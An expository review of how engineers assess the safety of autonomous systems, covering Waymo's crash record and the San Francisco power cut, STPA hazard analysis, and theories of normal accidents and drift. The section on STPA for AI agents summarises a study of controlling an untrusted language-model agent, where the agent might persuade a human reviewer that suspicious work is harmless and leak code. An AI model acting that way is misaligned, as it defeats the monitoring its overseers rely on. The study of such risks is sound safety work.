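Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has almost reached the smallest of these distances, reporting more than 270 million driverless miles up to the end of June 2026. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over that distance, so it is too early to conclude much about deaths. Injuries are more common, so they provide more evidence. Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. It also reports 95 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury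 or death, a reduction of 55, which implies about 3 crashes compared with the 58 expected for human drivers.

These are the company's own figures, but other evidence mostly supports them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than among human drivers, though the rate was higher in Austin (Benzinga, *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities*, 2026). *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an analysis by Kusano and colleagues of 56.7 million miles, in which collisions between vehicles at intersections fell the most. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which bodily-injury claims were 92 per cent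 lower than for the overall driving population. Together, these findings are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have had fewer crashes per mile than people on broadly similar roads.

Applying this record to next year's cars is harder, because the calculation is valid only if next year's miles resemble the earlier ones. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, so more than a third of its total comes from the first half of 2026. A strict statistician would restart the count after every software change that might affect safety. At its recent pace of roughly 100 million miles in six months, Waymo would then have to leave its software unchanged for about sixteen months to collect 275 million miles. Engineers can reasonably carry over some of the earlier evidence, but only if they have separate grounds for thinking the new version is no worse, so mileage alone fails the test of surviving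 learning and updates.

New kinds of road cause the same difficulty. Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in 2025, but its millions of miles on city streets had not shown whether its cars could handle roadworks on a freeway. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the company recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis in June 2026 after some had failed to recognise construction zones and closed ramps. It took corrective action, but in November three of its cars drove into a construction closure near Burlingame. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then barred the company from all the state's freeways. Waymo said the recent encounters on that freeway had caused no injuries or collisions.

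A denser fleet also weakens the result, because its cars meet one another more often per mile. If a company triples the number of cars in a city, they drive about three times as many miles but meet one another about nine times as often, since each of three times as many cars meets three times as many others. An average mile then includes about three times as many encounters between driverless cars, and the older miles contain little evidence about those. So far, Waymo's crash rate per million miles has been falling, although crashes involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

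Cars that share software can also fail together. Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025), in *Science of Safe AI*, note that one bad driver does less harm than a whole fleet with the same fault in its decision-making. For such failures, the number of miles driven matters less as evidence than how often the whole fleet has been under strain, for example in a large power cut. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one in ten large power cuts causes such a failure, a company's fleet would need to get through about 30 of them without one.

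### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In doubtful cases, a car sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that it can proceed, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) presents these checks as a precaution that dated from the company's early deployment and had worked in smaller outages.

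They worked again for the first few hours. Waymo (2026), answering questions from the California Public Utilities Commission, said the trouble began at about 5 pm, when the number of requests rose far above normal. Remote workers took longer to respond, and some cars stood at dark junctions waiting for a reply. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that the company logged as needing outside help. In more than 96 per cent of these cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve the car, which happened at least 63 times according to the county transportation authority, SFCTA.

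Some of the stops happened away from dark traffic lights. Waymo also lists erratic drivers and heavy traffic among the possible causes. The stopped cars added to the traffic, so some stops probably contributed to others.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the consequences. A disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and a dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo 21 minutes after the city had first told the companies to keep their cars away. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. The agency identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It conceded that these records had not been kept for the purpose of evaluating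 driverless cars, and that the cars' effects were hard to separate from those of the power cut.

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the main problem was a shortage of remote workers' time. A test of one car would have missed this. A tester could have sent the car to one dark junction after another, and it would have either crossed by itself or received a prompt answer, because a single car could never use up the remote workers' time.

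Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how many remote operators it has for each car, but invented numbers can show how the shortage develops. Suppose 20 workers each need one minute per request, and each car drives for 10 minutes between requests. The workers can answer 20 requests a minute. A fleet of 100 cars sends about 9 a minute, so hardly any car waits. A fleet of 800 would send about 73 a minute if no car had to wait for a worker, far more than the workers can handle. Each worker then serves 40 cars in turn, so each car gets an answer only once every 40 minutes, driving for 10 of those minutes and standing still for the other 30. At any moment about 600 of the 800 cars are stationary, although each car works exactly as it would in the smaller fleet.

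A power cut can also reduce the help available. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that this one knocked out mobile phone networks as well as traffic signals. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reported that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for rules to guarantee backup remote operations in a catastrophe.

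Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests. Waymo can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. This should shorten the queue, but it removes some human checks, so safety at dark junctions will depend more on the cars' own decisions.

The DMV and the Public Utilities Commission said they were looking into the event, but most of the detailed public evidence comes from Waymo and the city. The city asked for mandatory emergency plans that take fleet size into account. Its mayor called for statewide standards in July 2026, after Waymo cars contributed to gridlock during the Fourth of July celebrations, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that Waymo received final approval in August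 to expand across the rest of the Bay Area and much of Southern California.

### Does this need new theory?

*Assured Autonomy* (2020), by Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, reports on three workshops funded by the US National Science Foundation. It concludes that assurance, the work of justifying confidence in a system, needs "a major re-think" for autonomous systems because they are more complex than any system for which engineers have established methods. It also warns that an assurance argument holds only in its intended context and can't be settled once and for all. Rueß and Burton also see no adequate framework for such systems. Alur and colleagues, reporting on a workshop five years after Topcu's, still listed basic questions as unsolved, including how to define safety in a given application and how to check that a system meets the definition.

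The opposing view is that engineers already have many of the methods they need and that companies don't use them. San Francisco's experience supports this. Waymo described the power cut as a novel challenge, but the city replied that everyone knows widespread power cuts and earthquakes will happen. There had also been a warning in June 2025, when dispatchers handling an emergency had to call Waymo's hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. An analyst who treated the fleet and its remote workers as one system could have predicted the queue for remote help using the mathematics of overloaded telephone exchanges, which the Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang worked out more than a century ago.

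The freeway incidents are better evidence for the re-think. Any competent analyst would list "car enters a construction zone" as a hazard, and Waymo had known about it for months. But listing it doesn't show whether new software will recognise the next unusual arrangement of cones and signs. Existing methods also offer little help with groups of cars whose makers keep their software secret. It seems sensible to require these methods now, since they could have prevented much of the trouble in San Francisco, and to treat learned components and unplanned groups as open research problems.

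Rueß and Burton discuss avoiding some of the research by adding a simple conventional controller that overrides the learned software whenever its proposed action looks unsafe. Engineers can then analyse the simple controller by traditional methods. Rueß and Burton consider this useful for only a fairly small class of systems. It also depends on having a safe action to switch to. For a single car, that action is often to stop, but hundreds of cars stopping at once can block streets that ambulances need.

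## What does treating safety as a control problem reveal?

A thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with a target and turns the heating on or off. It can keep the temperature steady even though nobody has listed all the doors that people might leave open. Nancy Leveson's accident model STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) treats safety in much the same way. In STAMP, an accident happens because nothing enforced the system's *safety constraints*, which are limits on its behaviour, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. The traditional model instead treats an accident as a chain of failures, which engineers prevent by strengthening the parts or putting barriers between the links. STAMP includes broken parts as one of several reasons why control can be inadequate.

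A *controller* is a person, program or organisation that steers a process by giving commands and receives *feedback* about the results. It also has a *process model*, which represents the state of the process and how it will respond to commands. Diemert and Weber (2023) point out in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* that this model can be inaccurate. On Mars Polar Lander, the touchdown flag was part of the software's process model. The flag falsely indicated that the lander had touched down, which led to a command that would have been right if it were already on the ground.

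Missing feedback can do damage even when no part is defective. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a flight simulator at the University of Graz that had the same pedals as the real aircraft. The pedals often broke in the simulator but not in the aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it comes to a stop, but the simulator didn't reproduce this. Without that cue, pilots braked harder and for longer. The best remedy was to change the simulator's software, though an engineer who looked only at the pedals might have ordered stronger ones.

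Leveson and Thomas use "control" broadly to include interlocks, maintenance procedures, laws, insurance and workplace culture, so an analyst can put the warehouse manager's hourly targets in the same diagram as the robots' brakes. But almost any accident will then fit the STAMP model, because in hindsight some form of control was always inadequate. STAMP's ability to explain past accidents is therefore weak evidence for it. A better test is whether it helps analysts find hazards in advance that they would otherwise miss.

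### The warehouse in four steps

Leveson based the method STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) on STAMP. An analyst can begin STPA before a detailed design exists and refine the analysis as the design develops.

**Losses and hazards.** The analyst first asks the people with a stake in the warehouse which losses they want to prevent. Suppose they name injury (L1), damage to robots or goods (L2) and late orders (L3). She then lists the hazards that could lead to these losses:

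- H1: Two robots are heading towards each other in the aisle (L1, L2, L3).
- H2: A robot is closer to a person than its stopping distance (L1).
- H3: Robots cannot get through the aisle (L3).

"Brake failure" doesn't belong on this list because it is a possible cause of a hazard, and naming causes this early makes it easy to overlook others. Leveson and Thomas also advise against the word "unsafe" in a hazard, since "a robot drives unsafely" doesn't specify what to prevent. They suggest listing no more than about seven to ten hazards.

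An analyst turns a hazard into a safety constraint by stating that it must not happen. H1 becomes "two robots must never head towards each other in the aisle". The analyst can add a second constraint that if two robots do head towards each other, they must detect this and stop before they collide.

The next step is to draw the control structure, which shows who controls what. The manager sets hourly targets for the supervisor. The supervisor can halt all the robots and restart them. The scheduler gives a robot permission to enter the aisle and can withdraw it. Each robot's program commands its motors and brakes to drive, turn or stop. Feedback runs the other way. Wheel sensors send readings to the robot's program, and robots signal the scheduler when they have left the aisle. The scheduler draws a map on the supervisor's screen, and the manager receives a count of boxes every hour.

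Drawing this diagram exposes two weaknesses. The manager hears about boxes but not near misses, so he may raise the targets without knowing that the risk has grown. The supervisor's map comes from the scheduler, so any errors in the scheduler's records will also appear on her screen, which makes her a poor check on the scheduler.

**Unsafe control actions.** The analyst now checks whether each command could lead to a hazard in any of four cases: (1) the controller doesn't give it; (2) the controller gives it; (3) it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order; or (4) it lasts too long or ends too soon. An *unsafe control action* is a command that leads to a hazard in one of these ways in a particular context. The table shows the results for the scheduler's command "enter aisle", which stays valid until the robot has crossed or the scheduler withdraws it.

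| "Enter aisle" | Context | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | A robot is waiting and the aisle is empty | H3 |
| Given to robot B | Robot A is in the aisle, coming the other way | H1 |
| Given to either robot | A worker is in the aisle, picking up a dropped box | H2 |
| Given in the wrong order | Robot B goes first, but robot A is standing where B has to come out | H3 |
| Lasts too long | Robot B is held up at the entrance and uses its old permission after robot A has set off | H1 |
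| Ends too soon | Robot A is halfway along the aisle and stops there | H3 |

The FMEA lines for the same warehouse also included a scheduler that clears both robots at once, so an FMEA can find the problem in the second row. It is less likely to find the old permission, because nothing has failed when robot B acts on a command that nobody withdrew. The same questions might have helped before the San Francisco power cut. A remote worker's confirmation that a Waymo car may proceed is a command, and asking what happens if it comes too late soon leads to asking how long the queue could get. This is easier to see now than it would have been in 2019.

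**Loss scenarios.** The last step is to ask why each unsafe control action might happen. Take the second row. One reason the scheduler might let robot B in too soon is that its picture of the aisle is out of date, and this can happen as follows:

1. Robot A crosses the aisle and sends the message "aisle clear".
2. The radio network is busy and A gets no acknowledgement, so it sends the message again.
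3. The first copy arrives. The scheduler marks the aisle as empty and soon gives A permission to go back through.
4. Five seconds after A has set off, the second copy arrives. The scheduler marks the aisle as empty again.
5. The scheduler lets B in at the other end.

If the aisle is 40 metres long, A has covered 10 metres by then. The robots close the remaining 30 metres in 7.5 seconds, while the supervisor's screen wrongly shows B alone in the aisle. The robots' own sensors may still stop them in time, but the second safety constraint is now the only protection. Yet A repeated an unacknowledged message as its specification required, the network delivered both copies, and the scheduler updated its records when it received them.

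The scenario leads to a design requirement. The scheduler must number every crossing, each "aisle clear" message must include that number, and the scheduler must ignore any message that doesn't match the current crossing. A tester can check this by holding back a copy of a message and releasing it during the next crossing. The requirement also means that if every copy of the right message is lost, the scheduler will keep the aisle closed, which is hazard H3. The supervisor then needs a way to see the aisle that doesn't depend on the scheduler, such as a camera, before she reopens it.

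The method takes a lot of work even for this small example. The warehouse has eight kinds of command, counting the manager's targets, so the analyst has to ask 32 questions. If each command had six unsafe control actions, as "enter aisle" did, and each of those had three plausible causes, the analyst would have to examine 144 scenarios.

She would also have no proof that the 144 were all of them. The four questions make it hard to skip a command in the diagram, but they can't reveal a command, connection or context that she left out. An analyst who drew the radio link as a simple line, without thinking about queues, might never have found the delayed message.

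Another limitation of STPA is that it gives no probabilities. The fault tree for the warehouse gave a figure of 8 collisions in 10 million crossings. STPA produced a requirement to number the crossings, but an owner who can afford only one improvement can't tell from that whether better brakes would prevent more collisions. Leveson and Thomas defend the omission by arguing that software and people do not fail at random in the way probability calculations assume. They are partly right, because the scheduler will make the same mistake every time a message arrives at the wrong moment. But the delays vary, and an engineer could measure how often a copy arrives late enough to cause the mistake. She could use STPA to find the scenario and a fault tree to estimate how often it would lead to a collision, and some researchers do combine the two methods.

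### Several controllers at once

At Überlingen, TCAS and the air traffic controller gave the Tupolev crew opposite instructions, neither of which was clearly unsafe by itself. In basic STPA, the analyst examines one command at a time. The analyst can still find the conflict by writing the other controller's command in the context column, but this gets harder as the number of controllers grows.

In *Defining collaborative control interactions using systems theory*, Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023) set out a framework for such cases, which they call collaborative control. They start from human teams, whose members establish roles, hand authority to one another, keep a shared understanding of the situation, coordinate their actions and help one another close control loops. In the warehouse, robot A might help B close a loop by reporting a dropped box that B can't see yet.

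An extension of STPA known as STPA-Teaming uses this framework to look for unsafe combinations of commands. It directs the analyst to four kinds of trouble with authority, which are easy to imagine in the warehouse:

- A gap: a box is lying in the aisle, and each robot's software leaves it for the other robot to remove.
- An overlap: the supervisor and the scheduler both direct robot B, one telling it to reverse and the other to go on.
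- A faulty transfer: the supervisor takes over during a jam and hands control back, but the scheduler is still waiting for her to finish.
- A mismatch: the supervisor is responsible for stopping robot B, but the firm that owns it hasn't given her the means to do so.

The number of combinations rises quickly. Ten controllers that can each give or withhold a single command make 1,024 combinations. If each command can be right or go wrong in any of four ways, there are about 9.8 million. STPA-Teaming therefore groups similar combinations and uses software to work through them. An analyst might first consider only whether none, one or several of the controllers give a command, and identify which ones only where that matters. In a case study of crewed and uncrewed aircraft working as a team, the method found causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. This is encouraging,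 but the study compared the method with another analysis, not with what happened in flight.

*Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* is closer to operational experience, applying another extension, STPA-Coordination, to a drone certification programme at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. Observers of missions with several drones had recorded poor communication, unclear roles, and differences between the goals of the human operators and the autonomous agents. The analysis organised these problems into control structures and unsafe control actions. However, explaining problems after they have been observed is easier than predicting them.

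Aircraft designers will soon need good predictions. In *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, Neogi, Graydon and colleagues (2025) discuss electric aircraft that take off vertically and divide work between people and machines in unfamiliar ways. They argue that making such operations safe requires knowledge from relevant, reproducible research.

### Why equals don't fit into a hierarchy

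STAMP arranges controllers in levels, and each level imposes constraints on the one below. Air traffic control is a good example. Leveson and Thomas point out that if airlines could fly whenever and wherever they liked, too many flights might try to land at Heathrow at 5 pm. An authority above the airlines prevents this, even though some aircraft then have to take a worse route.

Suppose the warehouse owner removes the scheduler and lets the robots settle between themselves who goes first. Robot A slows down when it sees B approach, and B speeds up when it sees A slow down. Each robot is now both a controller and part of the process the other is trying to control. If the analyst puts A above B in the diagram, she will tend to overlook how B changes what A does. She can draw them side by side with arrows in both directions, but then no controller in the diagram is responsible for preventing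 both robots from being in the aisle at the same time.

An analyst can sometimes restore the hierarchy by adding a rule, such as "the robot coming from the storeroom goes first", and treating whoever makes the rule as the higher controller. Traffic law does this for human drivers. This works if somebody has the authority to impose a rule and knows which rule is needed. Four driverless cars from different makers that all wait for one another at a junction have no such authority over them, at least until a regulator notices the problem. The analyst could instead use the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which maps activities and doesn't require anyone to be in charge.

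Given a good diagram of two robots, neither of which controls the other, an analyst using STPA can identify "robot B speeds up while robot A is hesitating" as an unsafe control action. But STPA wasn't built to predict whether the robots will settle into a steady pattern or keep triggering reactions in each other. For that, she needs equations for how fast each one reacts.

### Do analysts find more with STPA?

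Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, and took much less time and money. They also report that in some comparisons, the system had already had an accident that the analysts didn't know about, and only those using STPA found its cause. Such a blind test is good evidence if the analysts really didn't know about the accident, but the handbook gives few details about the comparisons.

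Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) note in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* that the earlier comparisons of STPA with methods such as FMEA came from researchers who had developed or helped develop STPA. One comparison they describe examined a procedure that lets aircraft change altitude over the ocean where the usual separation rules would prevent it. The researchers, including Leveson, derived 19 safety requirements that were missing from both official analyses. Another team that included Leveson and Thomas compared STPA with the fault trees used to certify a Japanese cargo spacecraft, and reported finding all the causes in the fault trees as well as additional ones in the software and system design. These results show that STPA can add to an existing official analysis, but not how much a second team using a different method would have added.

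Sulaman and colleagues published their own comparison of STPA and FMEA in the *Software Quality Journal*. They used a collision-avoidance system for cars, which warns the driver of an obstacle ahead and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. One researcher had already analysed it with STPA. A second, who had long experience of testing, analysed it with FMEA from the same documents without looking at the earlier results. The two then matched their lists.

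The STPA list had 22 hazards and the FMEA list had 21. Sulaman and colleagues report that 13 were common to both, 9 were unique to STPA and 8 were unique to FMEA. But in their detailed matching, two of the STPA hazards each correspond to two FMEA hazards, so 13 entries on the FMEA list match only 11 on the STPA list. That leaves 11 hazards that only the STPA analyst found.

Only the STPA analyst listed the danger of the car braking unnecessarily. Only the FMEA analyst listed an attacker who sends false measurements, and a failure to switch from automatic to manual braking. Missing the switching failure counts against STPA, because the switch is a handover of control, which STPA ought to be good at finding. That failure also had the joint highest risk score in the FMEA. The two methods found similar numbers of software problems, although advocates of STPA had said that traditional methods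 could not identify them. STPA did better on causes, for example by prompting the analyst to consider delayed messages. Only two hazards involving interactions between components were unique to one method, and both came from STPA. Neither analyst found a hazard from human error, perhaps because the system involves people so little.

Sulaman and colleagues estimated that the two analyses took about the same time, though they didn't measure it precisely. Their estimate doesn't support the claim that STPA takes far fewer resources. They also point out that FMEA ranks risks, which STPA doesn't do. In their version of FMEA, the analyst rates severity, probability and difficulty of detection from 1 to 5 and multiplies the ratings. These scores need care because a severe risk can score low. The attacker, for example, was rated 5 for severity but 1 for probability and 3 for difficulty of detection,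 which gives only 15 out of a possible 125.

Because only one analyst used each method, we can't tell how much of the difference came from the methods and how much from the analysts. Sulaman and colleagues acknowledge that two analysts who start with the same information will very probably get different results. They suggest a follow-up in which teams of three or four analysts each try one method, to study the effects of teamwork as well. Separating the effects of the methods from those of the people would require several teams for each method.

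The overlap between the lists can also be used to estimate roughly how many hazards both analysts missed, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. The FMEA analyst found 19 hazards, counting doubled entries once, and the STPA analyst found 11 of these, or 58 per cent. If the STPA analyst also found 58 per cent of all the hazards, the total is about 38, eight more than the 30 that the two found together. This assumes that the analysts' oversights were independent. The programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment tended to go wrong on the same inputs, and analysts may well overlook the same hazards, so the real total could be higher. It therefore makes sense for a safety engineer with enough time to use both methods.

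### Learned components and changing software

STPA has become popular with researchers who study machines that learn. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers that applied it to such systems. Autonomous road vehicles were the most common subject, and four papers dealt with groups of mobile robots. Only two of the 31 modelled how developers build the system as well as how it runs, and none looked inside the learned component.

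If a robot's vision program mistakes a shadow for a box, an ordinary STPA can lead to the requirement that the robot recognise shadows. The cause may be that none of the training pictures were taken in the evening, but the diagram doesn't include the people who collected them. Qi and colleagues propose an extension, DeepSTPA, that adds control loops for preparing data and training the component, and also represents the layers inside a neural network. They tried it on a learned emergency-braking system. The extra loops give the analyst more places to look for causes, but also more questions to answer.

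Software that changes in service raises a separate problem. Diemert and Weber sort changes into four types according to how an engineer can show that they are safe. The examples here come from the warehouse:

- Changes that don't affect safety, such as a robot choosing a different time to recharge.
- Switching among settings that engineers have shown to be safe in all conditions, such as two approved low speeds.
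- Switching among settings that are safe only in certain conditions, such as a higher speed for dry floors. The robot must check the floor first.
- Changes that nobody can approve in advance, such as a new way of driving that the robot has learned. The system has to assess these while it is running.

This helps answer whether an analysis still holds after an update. For the first three types, the engineer can cover the changes in the original analysis, provided the robot's checks work. The last type leaves the hardest part for later, because somebody still has to build a program that judges whether a newly learned behaviour is safe. Diemert and Weber tried their method on three systems from the research literature.

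### STPA for AI agents

STPA also applies to software that doesn't run a physical machine. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied it to a published scenario in which an AI company uses a language-model agent for its own research without knowing whether it can trust the agent. The company uses monitoring programs and human reviewers to stop the agent from leaking confidential code. Mylius drew up a control structure with at least 24 commands, which gives at least 96 questions, four for each command, and traced four of the unsafe control actions to possible causes.

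Some of the causes were technical, such as a reset command that doesn't fully work and nobody checks. Others involved people. The team that shuts down the agent might delay because the company is rushing to finish its research, or the agent might persuade a reviewer that suspicious work is harmless. An analyst who tested only the monitoring software would probably have missed these. Mylius doesn't claim that only STPA could have found them, and the safety argument he started from was a sketch that its writers never meant to be complete. The system was hypothetical, so he couldn't compare the results with real operation. He recommends a trial on a real system with information from its developers.

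Mylius expects AI companies to object that STPA takes too much labour. He cites a pilot project at Google in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in an existing service. According to a report that Thomas co-wrote, an earlier analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This suggests that even a modest effort can be worthwhile, but the engineers made that judgement in hindsight, and Thomas also co-wrote the STPA handbook. Companies might also object that the results are subjective. Mylius replies that expert judgement may be the best option when data are scarce and the potential harm is severe. That is a reasonable defence of using judgement, but it would be stronger if he had shown that a second expert reached similar conclusions.

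Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, tried to make the last step of STPA easier for people who run AI systems. In a simple loop with one controller, they examined the controller's decision rules, its process model, the process it controls, and the sensors and delays in between. For each part, they wrote prompts about features of AI that could cause people to lose control of the system. They demonstrated the prompts on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor online chats, so this work also has not been checked against real operation. They say they have not yet fully addressed systems with several AI agents or with no single controller, and they leave open whether the approach would work for AI far more capable than today's.

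Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, went further and turned the results of the analysis into rules that a program could enforce. Their example is a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send emails. A user adds a sensitive medical appointment that clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in its email to the user's colleagues. Each tool works as intended, and the leak comes from using them in sequence.

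Doshi and colleagues adapted STPA by starting with what the people affected care about. The user wants privacy, so a leak of private information is a loss. Her colleagues want to hear about changes promptly, so a late notice is also a loss. The researchers turned these losses into two precise requirements. Every email must leave out data that its recipient shouldn't see, and every change to an event must lead directly to one email to each attendee. A separate program should block any step that breaks these rules, because the agent can't be relied on to follow them.

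Doshi and colleagues tested the rules on a model written in Alloy, a language for describing systems in formal logic. Alloy's software tries every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. It quickly found sequences that leaked private data without the rules but found none with them, and the agent could still reschedule a meeting and notify people. Most hazard analyses provide less than this, but the result applies only to the model and to sequences within the length limit. It also assumes that every piece of data has the right privacy label. The researchers had not yet built the program that would enforce the rules in real agents. Even a perfect enforcement program would have let the email through if nobody had thought of privacy at the start.

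### Can language models do the work?

Much of STPA consists of asking the same questions about each command, so researchers have tried using language models to do it. Mylius considers this a potential advantage of the method, because a model can help more easily with small, well-defined tasks than with an open-ended search for dangers.

In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built a tool that creates an empty entry for each combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action. A language model has to fill in every entry with either an unsafe control action or a reason why none applies. This prevents the model from skipping a combination, but the model also writes the list of controllers and commands, and it can still leave some out.

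The tool, run with models from five vendors, listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. Tetteh and colleagues describe the process as stable, but they had trouble measuring how far two models agreed. An early version compared the labels on the entries and reported total disagreement because the models had given the same controllers different names. Comparing the words instead showed some agreement, and comparing the meanings raised the figure by another 43 to 61 percentage points. Anyone measuring agreement between human analysts will face the same difficulty.

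Tetteh and colleagues also applied STPA to their own tool and found hazards that included references to safety standards that don't exist and constraints too vague to test. From these hazards they derived 29 rules for the tool. On 20 test prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, the 21 rules that govern what the model writes raised its average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85. In an early experiment, stronger rules had also seemed to make the tool cover every issue on a checklist, but the effect disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment with fixed random settings, which is a good reason not to trust a single run of such a tool.

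None of these measurements shows how many real hazards the models miss. A better test would be to give the models the design documents of a system that later had an accident, as Leveson and Thomas report doing with human analysts. The accident would have to be one that nobody had written about publicly, because a language model may well have been trained on the investigation reports on Überlingen and Mars Polar Lander.

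## Can harm build up from ordinary variation when nothing breaks?

An analyst using STPA looks for commands that are wrong in their context. But some harm comes from differences so small that nobody would call them wrong, such as a supervisor who reacts in four seconds instead of three, or a robot that sets off a little sooner than usual. Three theories explain how such differences can end in an accident. In the first, the cause is the design of the system. In the second, it is pressure to work faster and more cheaply, and in the third, it is the way ordinary variations can reinforce one another.

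### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory after the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in 1979 and set it out in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He sorted systems by two properties, interactions and coupling. Interactions are *linear* when steps follow a sequence that people know and can see, as on an assembly line, and *complex* when parts affect one another in ways that operators don't expect or can't observe at the time. Coupling is *tight* when events follow one another quickly with little slack, and *loose* when people have time to stop, improvise or find a substitute.

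Perrow argued that in a system with both complex interactions and tight coupling, such as a nuclear plant, a few small failures will sooner or later combine in a way nobody foresaw and spread before the operators can work out what is happening. He called this a normal accident because it follows from the nature of the system, however rarely it happens. A university also has complex interactions, but its coupling is loose, so a problem in one department seldom stops the others from working. A dam has tight coupling, but its interactions are fairly simple.

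Perrow did not think that better engineering or management could prevent normal accidents. Safety devices add new interactions, as the spare sensors did on Mars Polar Lander. People on the spot need to use their own judgement to deal with complex interactions, but a tightly coupled system needs a strict central plan that everyone follows at once. Perrow thought no organisation could do both. He recommended giving up nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

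Critics object that there is no agreed way to measure Perrow's two properties. He placed industries on his chart by judgement, and after an accident people can easily decide that the system must have been complex and tightly coupled. Some organisations also seem to do what he thought impossible. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations that did dangerous work for years with very few serious accidents. On US Navy aircraft carriers they found a strict hierarchy for routine work, but when flight operations got busy, people deferred to whoever knew most about the problem, whatever their rank.

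Perrow's defenders reply that some of these organisations don't have both of his properties. The wide gaps between aircraft, for example, keep air traffic control loosely coupled. A long safe record is also weak evidence when accidents are rare. If a plant has a serious accident once in 50 years on average, it has a 55 per cent chance of getting through any 30 years without one. A hundred such plants will together have an accident about every six months.

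In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan found support for Perrow in the history of US nuclear weapons. The weapons had never caused an accidental war, but Sagan found many near misses. On 28 October 1962, at the end of the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile on its way from Cuba to Florida. A satellite had come over the horizon just as they were running a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba.

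Sagan's evidence shows that a system with a good safety record can still be very dangerous. But if an accident counts in favour of Perrow's theory and decades without one don't count against it, it is hard to see what would prove the theory wrong. Perrow also gave no way to calculate how often a normal accident should happen. The two properties he identified are still useful as a warning to anyone who wants to run a complex system with less slack.

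### Drift towards the boundary

In Perrow's account, a plant can be as dangerous on the day it opens as it will be 20 years later. Jens Rasmussen was more interested in how a safe system becomes dangerous. In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), he pictured the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries. The business loses too much money beyond the first, the staff have more work than they can manage beyond the second, and accidents happen beyond the third.

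Managers push the work away from the cost boundary, and staff push it away from the workload boundary by looking for easier ways to do it. Together these pressures tend to move it towards the accident boundary. People see costs every month and feel their workload every day, but they usually can't see how close they are to an accident. Backup safeguards make this worse because if one lapses, the others still work, so nothing happens and nobody learns that the margin has shrunk.

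Suppose the warehouse manager raises the hourly target. The supervisor used to check a camera before reopening the aisle after a jam, but the scheduler's map has always been right, so she stops checking. The firm that owns robot B shortens the robot's pause at the entrance. Each change saves a few seconds and looks safe as long as everyone else remains careful. Rasmussen argued that after enough such changes, a normal variation in somebody's behaviour can set off an accident, and that if that variation hadn't occurred, another would probably have set one off.

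One of his examples was the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left Zeebrugge on 6 March 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep, and the captain had no indicator to show that they were open. The bow was also low in the water because the crew had filled ballast tanks so that the harbour's ramp could reach the upper car deck. A sister ship had sailed with open doors in 1983 and arrived safely. Different people had made the decisions about the ballast, the timetable and the crew's duties, and each could see only part of the risk. Sleeping on duty is a failure by most standards, so ordinary variation wasn't the only cause, but drift explains why one person's lapse was enough to sink the ship.

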